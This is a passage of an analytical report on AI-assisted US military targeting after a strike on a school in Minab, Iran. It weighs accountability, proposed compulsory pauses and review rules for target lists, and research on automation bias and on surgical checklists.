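Just Security also thought it unlikely that commanders could be held responsible unless someone had specifically warned them that the building was wrongly classified. The alerts that CNN later described probably do not meet that test, because they warned that a record was ten years old, not that the building was a school. Proceeding despite such alerts does fit the UN experts' description of an attacker who knows of a substantial risk and goes ahead. Just Security considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge for individual cases, since a prosecutor could rely on negligence. The prosecutor would still have to connect the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when one agency kept the record, an analyst left a note elsewhere and a different command approved the strike.

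The White House and the State Department rejected the UN findings. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Pentagon declined to comment. A senior administration official repeated to the Los Angeles Times that the United States does not target civilians, but the main finding concerns how carefully US forces checked the target, not whether they meant to hit a school.

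### The unpublished investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The full investigation began in March, and by September those officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. President Donald Trump nevertheless said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

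In mid-October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report.

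Congress may try to force the release of the investigation's final report. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft contains language with a similar aim. But the House bill's 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still under way.

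## What pauses have been proposed for AI-supported strikes, and what would they cost?

Commanders reportedly passed over the warnings about old records before the Minab strike. Nothing forced them to wait, whereas an institutional pause would have.

The four main kinds of pause proposed for AI-supported strikes are a minimum time before approval, a review date on every target entry, a delay when a decision crosses a risk threshold, and an automatic stop after an attack kills civilians. The least disruptive would add five seconds, while the most disruptive would take a targeting system out of use in the middle of a war.

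### Five seconds before approval

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The group wrote the rule for weapons that can attack on their own, not for target lists. It would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles. Systems that shoot down incoming projectiles would be exempt, because a device that protects a tank from a rocket has only milliseconds to act. Commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress.

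The proposed length of the pause comes mostly from research on driving. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* cites studies of people taking back control of an automated car. With less than three seconds, they hardly understood the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. The group also cites military research to show that a delay can be too long. In that research, people were worse at telling friend from foe when position data arrived about ten seconds late. This is weaker support, because late data is a different problem from taking time to think.

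Two accidents with the US Patriot air-defence system show the difficulties such a rule faces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot operator had less than ten seconds to react before the battery shot down an allied Tornado jet. The group concedes that this doesn't prove a five-second minimum would have saved the crew. The Army then added a pause by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a deliberate step before firing. In a later accident, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, but the order removed the pause and the system automatically attacked a friendly aircraft. The officer either did not know that the order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure.

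Applying the rule to a target list would take little time. One person approving 1,000 targets at five seconds each would need about 83 minutes. But the rule might also change very little. Army leaders aim for 1,000 decisions an hour, which already gives each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per decision. A five-second minimum would slow approvals only if one person handled all 1,000 in the hour, at 3.6 seconds each.

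In a few seconds, an officer could catch a mistake that shows on the screen, such as a click on the wrong row or a bus where the folder describes a missile launcher. The pause would not help when the information is wrong but looks right. Air Force Times reports that an Air Force targeting AI was about 25% accurate in real conditions while rating its own confidence at 90%. An officer who saw that 90% rating could not discover the real accuracy by looking at it for five seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls five seconds a minimum and says commanders could require longer where many civilians live nearby, the type of target is ambiguous or the action is hard to undo.

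### A review date on every entry

To catch an outdated record, the check has to start long before anyone proposes a strike. The United States already has parts of a system of review dates, since its commands set their own limits on the age of intelligence and target images get a five-year review. Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for a binding review date on every entry, though the outdated record of the Minab school is the obvious argument for one.

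Suppose that 1% of the sites on a target list change their use each year (the real rate is unknown). After t years without a check, the share that has changed is 1 − e^(−0.01t). After ten years, that is 9.5%, or about 95 of 1,000 entries. If staff properly recheck every entry once a year and spread the work evenly over the year, the average entry was last checked six months ago, and about 5 of the 1,000 are outdated at any moment.

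The same formula gives the results for other intervals. The hours assume thirty minutes per review.

| Time between reviews | Outdated entries at any moment, of 1,000 | Reviews per year | Analyst hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review for ten years | 95 (at the end) | 0 | 0 |
| Five years | 25 | 200 | 100 |
| One year | 5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Three months | 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

Shortening the period from five years to one year takes 400 more hours a year and keeps about 20 more outdated entries off the list. Shortening it again to three months takes another 1,500 hours and keeps off only about four more. It would make sense to set different periods for different sites, perhaps three months for a building in a crowded town and several years for a radar on a remote hill.

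These assumptions bias the estimate in both directions. A barracks that becomes an ammunition depot has changed its use but is still a lawful target, so fewer than 95 of the old entries would be unlawful to attack. But armies disperse and families move when war looks likely, so a peacetime rate of change would then be too low.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every change. If they notice only 60% of them, a yearly review leaves about 12 outdated entries at any moment instead of 5, because each missed change stays on the list for at least another year. If reviewers missed the same kind of change every time, those errors would pile up, and each would carry a recent review date that made it look reliable.

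A scheduled review can't catch a change that happens the next day. A reviewer who looks only at overhead images may also miss a clinic in an unmarked storehouse. Software could help with the first problem. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a witness at a congressional hearing covered by Military Times, said AI can detect changes in imagery. If it spotted a new fence or a playground, it could lock the entry before the review date.

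### What rechecking a whole list would take

Rechecking targets is hardest when staff have left it until the eve of a war. In a second illustration, a command rechecks 1,000 targets in one day at thirty minutes each, which takes 500 hours, or 42 analysts working twelve-hour shifts. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day, and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* (2026). The roughly 12,000 targets hit after the first day average about 300 a day, which 13 analysts could recheck at the same pace.

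Forty-two analysts are about twice as many people as the Maven cell had in the Army's exercises, but far fewer than the 2,000 staff whose performance the cell matched. If the software saves anything like that much labour, a force could use a small part of the saving for checks. Spread over the previous year, the same 500 hours would be about three months' work for one full-time analyst.

The actual staffing needs could be higher. Spending an hour on each target would double the number of analysts to 84, and some sites need someone who reads the local language. Recent images may also be harder to get than analysts, because reconnaissance aircraft and satellites are needed for other tasks just before an attack.

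### Delays when the risk is higher

*Governing Acceleration*, an essay in the Oxford Political Review by the Oxford undergraduate Anisha Mohammed, argues for restoring friction to decisions that AI has sped up. She suggests compulsory human review at important escalation thresholds, structured delays for especially risky decisions, and independent teams that challenge the software's recommendations before anyone acts on them. She worries that a confident, ranked recommendation can make disagreement look reckless and delay look incompetent. If a rule required the delay, officers wouldn't have to risk looking incompetent by asking for it.

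The essay doesn't specify the thresholds for a delay or how long it should last. For a target list, possible triggers include the first strike in a new country, the first attack on a new type of target, an unusually large batch of approvals, and a site among many homes.

A delay of this kind could give people time to consider the combined effect of the strikes and catch mistakes that checking each entry separately would miss. For example, each of 40 strikes on a city's electricity network might look acceptable by itself, while all 40 together would shut down the hospitals.

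A delay triggered by expected deaths could easily miss a case like Minab, though, because the error in the record also hides the risk. A threshold works better against bad records when it depends on something the same error can't affect, such as the date of the last check, the number of targets approved that day, or the distance to the nearest home on a public map.

How much a pause delays an attack depends almost entirely on where the threshold for pausing is set. If 50 of 1,000 targets cross it and wait for 24 hours, the first day's attack shrinks by 5%. If every building in a town crosses it, the pause may delay most of the first day's attack, and commanders will soon ask to change the threshold.

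### A stop after civilians have died

Brian Hudson, a political analyst writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, has proposed a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to temporarily stop using the AI system involved for comparable missions. Independent reviewers would then examine the data and the approvals, and the public would get an explanation of the system's role. Hudson compares this to the "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its makers agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new versions until they understand and fix the problem.

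Hudson adds that the Red Cross recommends reviews after operations, and re-testing or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality. That could stop a system sooner than his own rule would, because poor test results can raise concerns before anyone has died. The Air Force system with 25% accuracy seems to qualify for re-testing or suspension.

A stop rule like Hudson's could prevent later wrong strikes with the same cause as the first, but not the first itself. US forces hit about 12,000 more targets in Iran in the forty days after the Minab strike. If a quick review had traced the mistake to old records, staff could have locked the other old records during the war.

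But suspending Maven would not by itself have corrected any records, and planners could have kept using the same database without it. An article in Lawfare argues that the problem behind the school strike was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, with or without AI. On that view, a pause should cover everything that shares the suspected cause. The command might block strikes on every building that nobody has checked for five years, but keep using Maven to track a missile launcher that was moving that morning. Such a pause would also disrupt operations less than shutting down the main targeting system while troops depend on it.

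Hudson's rule would also work only if officials could tell whether the system was involved. In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify them, according to Airwars. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), from a joint investigation with Airwars, named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as a civilian killed in those strikes. CENTCOM later said it "did not know" whether it had used AI, so officials could not have decided whether his death should suspend Maven under the rule. To apply it, they would need an automatic log of the software that helped produce each target.

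Pausing a useful system after reports of civilian deaths also gives commanders a reason not to look for such deaths and an enemy a reason to invent them. Hudson requires "credible" evidence but does not say who would judge it. An office outside the command, with a deadline of a few days, would be a better judge than the unit that carried out the strike.

### The case for speed

Delaying a strike can also kill people. When rockets are falling on a base, the troops there need someone to destroy the launcher before it fires again, and its crew may drive away within minutes. Holding the strike for a second opinion may protect a family living near the launcher, but it leaves the troops, and any town the next rocket might hit, exposed for longer.

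Maven's use in Ukraine is probably the best example of how speed can help a country under attack. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps sent Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets after the Russian invasion. With Maven's help, it sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

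Other countries are building such tools too. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps at the time, told Manson that America's adversaries would force the choice to automate. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that even its proposed five-second pause would put the United States at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed. The Pentagon has made speed an official aim. In its 2023 AI strategy, it sought "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it), and in its 2026 strategy it called for an "AI-first" force, Military Times notes.

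Supporters also argue that better information spares civilians. One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians killed in the Kabul drone strike of August 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone video sooner. Another, who had seen a friendly-fire shooting in 2011, said an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Both men had worked on the product, and neither claim can be tested. Still, the idea behind them is reasonable. During one early raid, an algorithm noticed a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Software that can find hidden fighters might also detect children whom screeners would miss.

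### Fixed and fleeting targets

These arguments are much weaker for fixed targets, as they were for the legal duty to verify. An enemy's fast software may leave less time to hit its launchers, but an analyst could still have reviewed the record of a barracks a month earlier. Most of the time needed to meet a review date is spent before the war, when the work takes money and labour but doesn't slow operations in battle.

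If commanders have put off that work and 600 entries are locked on the first morning, the attack will be smaller, and air defences that survive it may shoot down aircrews the next day. This is a reason to pay for the reviews in peacetime and to check air-defence sites first.

Some targets are partly fixed and partly fleeting. The reported intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the Minab site needed a last-minute check, but staff could have established what the building was long before he was supposed to be inside.

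Some moving targets are known well in advance. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes an attack on a pickup truck in Somalia on 1 April 2018. A US task force had spent months developing the target, then rushed the attack. Its members watched live video and logged every "adult male" who got in or out, but never realised that the passengers included Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. Both died. Waiting until the truck next stopped might have given the team a better view, though people who had already misread hours of video might well have misread a few minutes more.

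### Did Maven spare civilians in Somalia?

Airwars, the group that counted the dead in Minab, has made one of the few attempts to test the claim about civilians with data. Its study, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the military introduced Maven's AI there in December 2017. At that stage, Maven mainly searched drone video for people and vehicles. The study uses Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces and of the civilians reported harmed in them.

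Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises figures showing that strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Civilians were reported killed or injured in about one strike in seven before Maven and in more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. Even the higher toll per strike is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size.

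The comparison also doesn't isolate Maven's effect, because US policy was changing at the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The change came about nine months before Maven, so it affects part of the earlier period and all of the later one. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that nobody can establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions.

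It isn't clear how much the troops in Somalia used the software. Kraus reports that special operators there first found it useless and disconnected it. They later found it sometimes helpful, though its detections were wrong more than half the time. Maven was therefore deployed but disconnected for part of the "after" period, and its early version is weak evidence about the system the military used in Iran.

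Counts of civilian deaths in Somalia are disputed. US Africa Command has confirmed only six in all its years of operations there, while Airwars lists 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. If Airwars used the same method in both periods, a consistent overcount or undercount would affect the comparison less than a change in how often local people reported deaths.

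Given these limits, the study doesn't show that Maven killed more civilians. But it found no fall in the civilian toll per strike, which is evidence against the confident claim that Maven spared them. Maven might have kept a bad toll from being worse, but its supporters would need evidence for that. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir, a spokesperson replied that Maven's superior technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply includes no figures.

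Shabibi's account of a 2019 raid in Syria suggests why better detection may not be enough. While US special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly found a vehicle, but nobody found out who was in it before the attack. Faster detection then gave the commander one more target to judge in the middle of a raid.

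### How waivers can empty a rule

A pause with no exceptions would eventually block a strike that troops urgently need. But if exceptions are easy to get, commanders will use them whenever they are busy, which is when mistakes are most likely.

The policy change in Somalia in effect waived the near-certainty rule for a whole region, so nobody had to explain why a particular strike should go ahead without meeting it. The attack on the pickup came a year later, under the looser rules. The Pentagon's investigation accepted that a woman and a child had died but concluded that the task force had followed standard procedures, and no one was held responsible. When an exception covers every strike in advance, investigators may later find no individual decision to question.

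The time that checking takes also works against the rule. Suppose that 400 entries on a list of 1,000 are locked because their review dates have passed. Checking them at thirty minutes each takes 200 hours, while signing a single waiver to release all 400 takes a minute. Even a separate two-minute waiver form for each entry would take only about 13 hours in total. A commander short of time will choose the waiver unless something other than paperwork discourages it.

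Of these proposals, the five-second rule from Americans for Responsible Innovation has the most developed waiver. Its best feature is that Congress is notified of each use, as it already is for covert action and some cyber operations, so people outside the command can see how often commanders set the rule aside. But mission need is a broad ground for a waiver, and the proposal sets no expiry date. It also doesn't say whether one waiver could cover an entire campaign, in which case Congress might receive a single notice for thousands of strikes.

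The group's handling of tank protection is a better model for predictable emergencies. The group exempts a defined class of systems in advance, for a physical reason that anyone can check. A rule on review dates could likewise exempt launchers that are about to fire. Waivers would then be reserved for unusual cases, and a sudden increase in them would be easy to notice.

For fixed targets, a waiver would be harder to abuse if it covered one entry, expired within a day and carried the name of an officer outside the team that wants the strike. The officer should have to give a reason that concerns the target itself, such as the enemy moving missiles out of the building that night, and not just that the campaign starts the next day.

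Some checks should still apply under the waiver. An analyst could spend five minutes comparing each entry with the latest image, a public map and the no-strike list. Checking 400 entries would take about 33 hours of work, which three analysts could finish in one twelve-hour shift. These checks might identify an entry as a school if it had its own website and a painted playground.

A daily limit on waivers would also help. A command might be allowed to waive review for 20 fixed targets a day, after which a more senior headquarters would have to approve each further waiver. Any limit would be a guess until tested, and a real emergency could require more waivers than it allows.

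Once the fighting allows, staff could learn more by examining the waived targets first. If these are wrong much more often than fully reviewed targets, the waivers are too easy to get. If they are wrong about as often, the review is probably not catching much, and adding more of it would waste analysts' time.

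## Does more time make people better at judging machine advice?

A pause prevents a wrong strike only if someone uses the time to find the mistake. Psychologists can test how well people do this by giving volunteers advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice, which measures automation bias. Some experiments also measure algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's sound advice.

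Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argued that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, because the person may rely on it too much. But people can also err by overruling the machine. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), the combat system of the US cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

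### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. They had either seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. The adviser was wrong about half the time.

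The comparison group came from an earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. The new study used the 702 participants who had attended university and were no older than 25. The earlier experiment found that automation bias didn't simply fall as people learned more about AI. The pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

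In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets followed its advice from a right answer to a wrong one 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for civilians. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials than the civilians did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing.

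Military training may explain the difference, but the groups differed in other ways. The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would give, while the cadets got 77%. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice on it. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI tools were more familiar.

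Algorithm aversion was almost equally common in the two groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures probably include many people who were right from the start. The AI gave correct advice in only about half the rounds, so a rate of 44% across all rounds would mean that cadets ignored correct advice almost nine times in ten. The calculation also used 516 cadet rounds, about the number expected if it included every easy round with an AI adviser, even those where the AI merely agreed with the cadet. The study is therefore better evidence about accepting bad advice than about rejecting good advice.

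It also can't show whether a longer look would have helped the cadets, because the rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible.

### Giving people longer to look

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, directly varied how long people had to decide. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a course, using facts such as absences and past failures, with an AI's prediction already on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early, so each case included a short compulsory pause. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, and participants should have known enough to question the altered version.

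People disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In the ordinary cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had. The extra time therefore seems to have helped people use what they knew, without making them more likely to disagree in general.

Each extra second increased the share of false predictions that people rejected by an estimated gain of about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). On that estimate, five more seconds, the minimum pause proposed to Congress, would lead people to reject about five more of every 100 false predictions, though the true gain could be from 0.5 to 9.

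The second experiment, with 479 participants, had a less encouraging result. This time the AI made its own mistakes, and participants could see three useful facts that it lacked, including how many hours each student studied. Some groups got more time when the AI was unsure, and one of these also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

| Group | Seconds per case when the AI was unsure | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong | Correct overall |
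|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Same time for every case | 17.5 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Time set at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| More time, plus the notice | 25 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Raising the time from 17.5 to 25 seconds made almost no difference to how often people corrected the AI, but adding the notice raised that rate by about six points. No group saw the notice without the extra time, so the experiment can't show whether the notice would have worked alone. People who never saw the AI's prediction did far better on these cases than any group that did. The best arrangement recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

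Extra time may have helped more in the first experiment because the errors were easier to see. The researchers chose cases where the facts pointed to the right answer and showed the opposite prediction beside them. A mistake that a system makes on its own is more likely to look plausible, such as classifying a school inside an old base wall as a military building.

As a side effect, people who got extra time on the uncertain cases, but no explanation for it, agreed with the AI less often when it was confident. They agreed 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long waits made the AI seem worse than it was. A command that holds certain targets back should therefore explain the delay to reviewers.

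### Thinking before the advice appears

Rastogi's participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, so they had to adjust their judgement away from it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to get people to think before they saw the AI's suggestion. They had 199 online workers look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the cases. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or press a button to ask for the suggestion.

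When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People who faced one of the three hurdles followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People who worked without the AI were right 49% of the time on the same cases. The hurdles modestly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions (by 0.36 standard deviations) and had a larger effect on correct answers, which rose by 0.66.

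The hurdles didn't reduce overall accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with a hurdle, 56% with AI but no hurdle, and 42% without AI. The experiment found no significant difference between the three hurdles, so it doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting for the advice.

People tended to give worse ratings to the designs that protected them best from the AI's mistakes, so analysts' complaints about a similar step in their software wouldn't be good evidence that it isn't working. The hurdles helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't.

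Answering before seeing the machine's advice may also become less useful with practice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's risk assessment for every case began to imitate it even in the answers they gave before seeing it. When the algorithm advised in only about a third of cases, people imitated it less. An analyst who has used Maven for a year might write "storehouse" before the software's label appears, because Maven usually labels roofs of that shape as storehouses. To keep their first answers independent, analysts may have to do some of their work without the software.

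Delay can also change what people think of the adviser. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* that slower responses helped people judge how accurate an algorithm was. But *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions* (2020) reported that people trusted an algorithm less when it took longer. Participants thought prediction was hard for humans but easy for machines, so they saw no merit in a machine's effort. A delay might therefore make reviewers more suspicious of all the advice without helping them pick out the bad advice.

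### Language models and medical specialists

Recent work on chatbots gives some support to that worry. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), the same language model produced every answer, yet the wait time changed how people rated the answers' quality. At 20 seconds some participants lost patience, and one wondered whether the internet connection had failed. *Worth the Wait* (2026) describes two opposing accounts of how people interpret response time, one of which is that they see speed as a sign of competence. Reviewers of a target list would be less likely to misread a delay if they knew that it was caused by a rule and not by the difficulty of the case.

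Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a task closer to reading a target folder. Participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to clean up polluted water in return for an end to lawsuits. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision based on seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all.

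With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Those who had it only at the beginning averaged 3.80, compared with 2.75 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who began alone tended to do better. The extra 20 minutes helped them a great deal but helped those who had started with the chatbot only modestly. People who started with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents than people without one. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they would have been poor judges of whether the chatbot was helping.

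The researchers found no case in which the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people catch false advice. It suggests that a pause helps more if analysts read the evidence before they open the machine's summary. When a launcher is about to fire and analysts have no time to read the evidence first, removing the software could make the decision worse.

Most of these experiments used people without special training, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts. Each estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments it led an expert to change an estimate from the correct side of a clinical threshold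 to the wrong side.

Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI and pushed their mistaken estimates further from the truth, but it didn't make these reversals more common. The larger errors could matter for casualty estimates, which can also be wrong by a little or a lot. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about time pressure, and some found that people in a hurry depend less on automation.

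### When almost every entry is correct

The machine advice was wrong in a quarter of Buçinca's cases, about 42% of the cases in Rastogi's first experiment and roughly half of the West Point rounds. A target list that any command would use should contain far fewer errors, which makes each one harder to catch.

People who search for something rare miss a larger share of it than they would if it were common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The classic experiments use visual searches, such as looking for weapons in pictures of luggage. After many pictures without a target, people tend to give up sooner on each one and to want stronger evidence before they report a find. Something similar seems to happen with machine advice. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate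 than when its accuracy varied.

Better software won't reduce wrong strikes as much as its accuracy suggests if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entries on a target list are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of them, so ten get through. If new software cuts the errors to ten but reviewers, who now rarely see one, catch only half, five get through. Errors on the list have fallen by 80%, but errors that survive review have fallen by only half. These catch rates are invented, and nobody appears to have published real ones for a targeting cell.

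False alarms make the reviewer's job harder. If a reviewer catches eight of the ten wrong entries and also objects to 5% of the 990 correct ones, about 50 of the 58 objections will be mistaken. A commander who has looked into a dozen objections and found no errors may stop taking them seriously, and the reviewer may stop raising them.

A longer pause doesn't do much about this, because people can stop searching long before the time runs out. Giving reviewers batches in which errors are more common would help more. If eight of the ten wrong entries are among the 100 oldest records, a reviewer who checks those 100 separately faces an error rate of 8% instead of 1%. Telling reviewers why the batch is separate would also give them a reason to keep looking.

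### More time, new information or a duty to object

The evidence that extra time alone helps is weakest when people can already see the machine's advice. In Rastogi's large experiment, extra time produced almost no gain, while in the small one it helped with errors that contradicted facts the participants could see. Buçinca's 30-second wait before the advice appeared is more promising. But participants in both studies had enough information to find the right answer, and an officer with only an outdated target folder may not.

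The evidence favours giving people new information along with more time. Rastogi's notice about the AI's confidence is the clearest example, although people learned from it only that the prediction was doubtful. The databases reportedly contained a similar warning about old Iranian records, and commanders went ahead anyway. A recent image or a public map would be more useful because it could show what was wrong. Analysts should also be able to look at it before they see the software's label.

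None of these experiments tested a duty to state a reason against the target. Buçinca and colleagues mention the related method of asking people to rule out an alternative, but didn't test it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs get people to engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. A duty to object might do this, because an analyst who has to write down the strongest sign that a building is not a storehouse has something specific to look for and can't finish just by waiting.

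The duty could also become an empty routine. Someone who must object to 300 entries in a shift will probably paste the same sentence into most of them. If superiors reward objections, analysts may start rejecting sound targets. A sensible first step would be to try the duty on a small group of entries, such as old records of buildings near homes, and compare the results with those of reviewers who get the same time and images but don't have to write anything.

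### How close is the laboratory to a targeting cell?

Online workers paid about $10 an hour to judge meals or school results differ greatly from officers choosing targets. The West Point and pathology studies give some reason to think that training and experience reduce reliance on bad advice. The time limits are more comparable, since Rastogi's range of 10 to 25 seconds includes the 20 seconds reported for some reviews of Lavender's output. The experiment by Zhi and colleagues is closer to the review of a fixed target that analysts can examine for half an hour, both in length and in the kind of reading involved.

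The participants in these experiments also worked alone and had no superior who wanted a particular answer. In a targeting cell, an analyst who questions the software may also be questioning a colonel who wants the list finished by evening. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest studying this with teams. If an analyst follows bad advice under orders, more time to think won't change the decision unless the analyst also has the authority to stop the strike.

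## What have compulsory pauses achieved in surgery, finance and elsewhere?

Surgeons, stock traders, gun buyers and FBI agents face compulsory pauses. Unlike the volunteers in laboratory experiments, they have work to finish or something they want, so they have a reason to avoid the pause. Researchers and auditors have measured what happened in each case.

### The surgical time-out

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The operating team goes through one part before the anaesthetic, another just before the first incision, and the last before the patient leaves the room. During the second part, the time-out, everyone should stop work while the team confirms aloud who the patient is, which operation is planned and where the surgeon will cut. The main US hospital accreditor made such a pause one of its safety goals for 2024, according to *The surgical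 time-out*.

The best-known evidence for the surgical checklist comes from Haynes and colleagues (2009), who introduced a 19-item version in eight hospitals in eight countries and compared patients before and after. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports that the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. *Surgical checklists* reports that deaths fell by 47%. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that of everything else that changed when the researchers arrived, including the staff's knowledge that someone was counting complications.

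Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied the same kind of change across Ontario, with a far larger sample. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the study included 109,341 patients before the checklist and 106,360 after. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. If complications had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the Ontario rate would have dropped to about 2.5%, and a study of this size would almost certainly have detected that. It could still have missed a small reduction in deaths.

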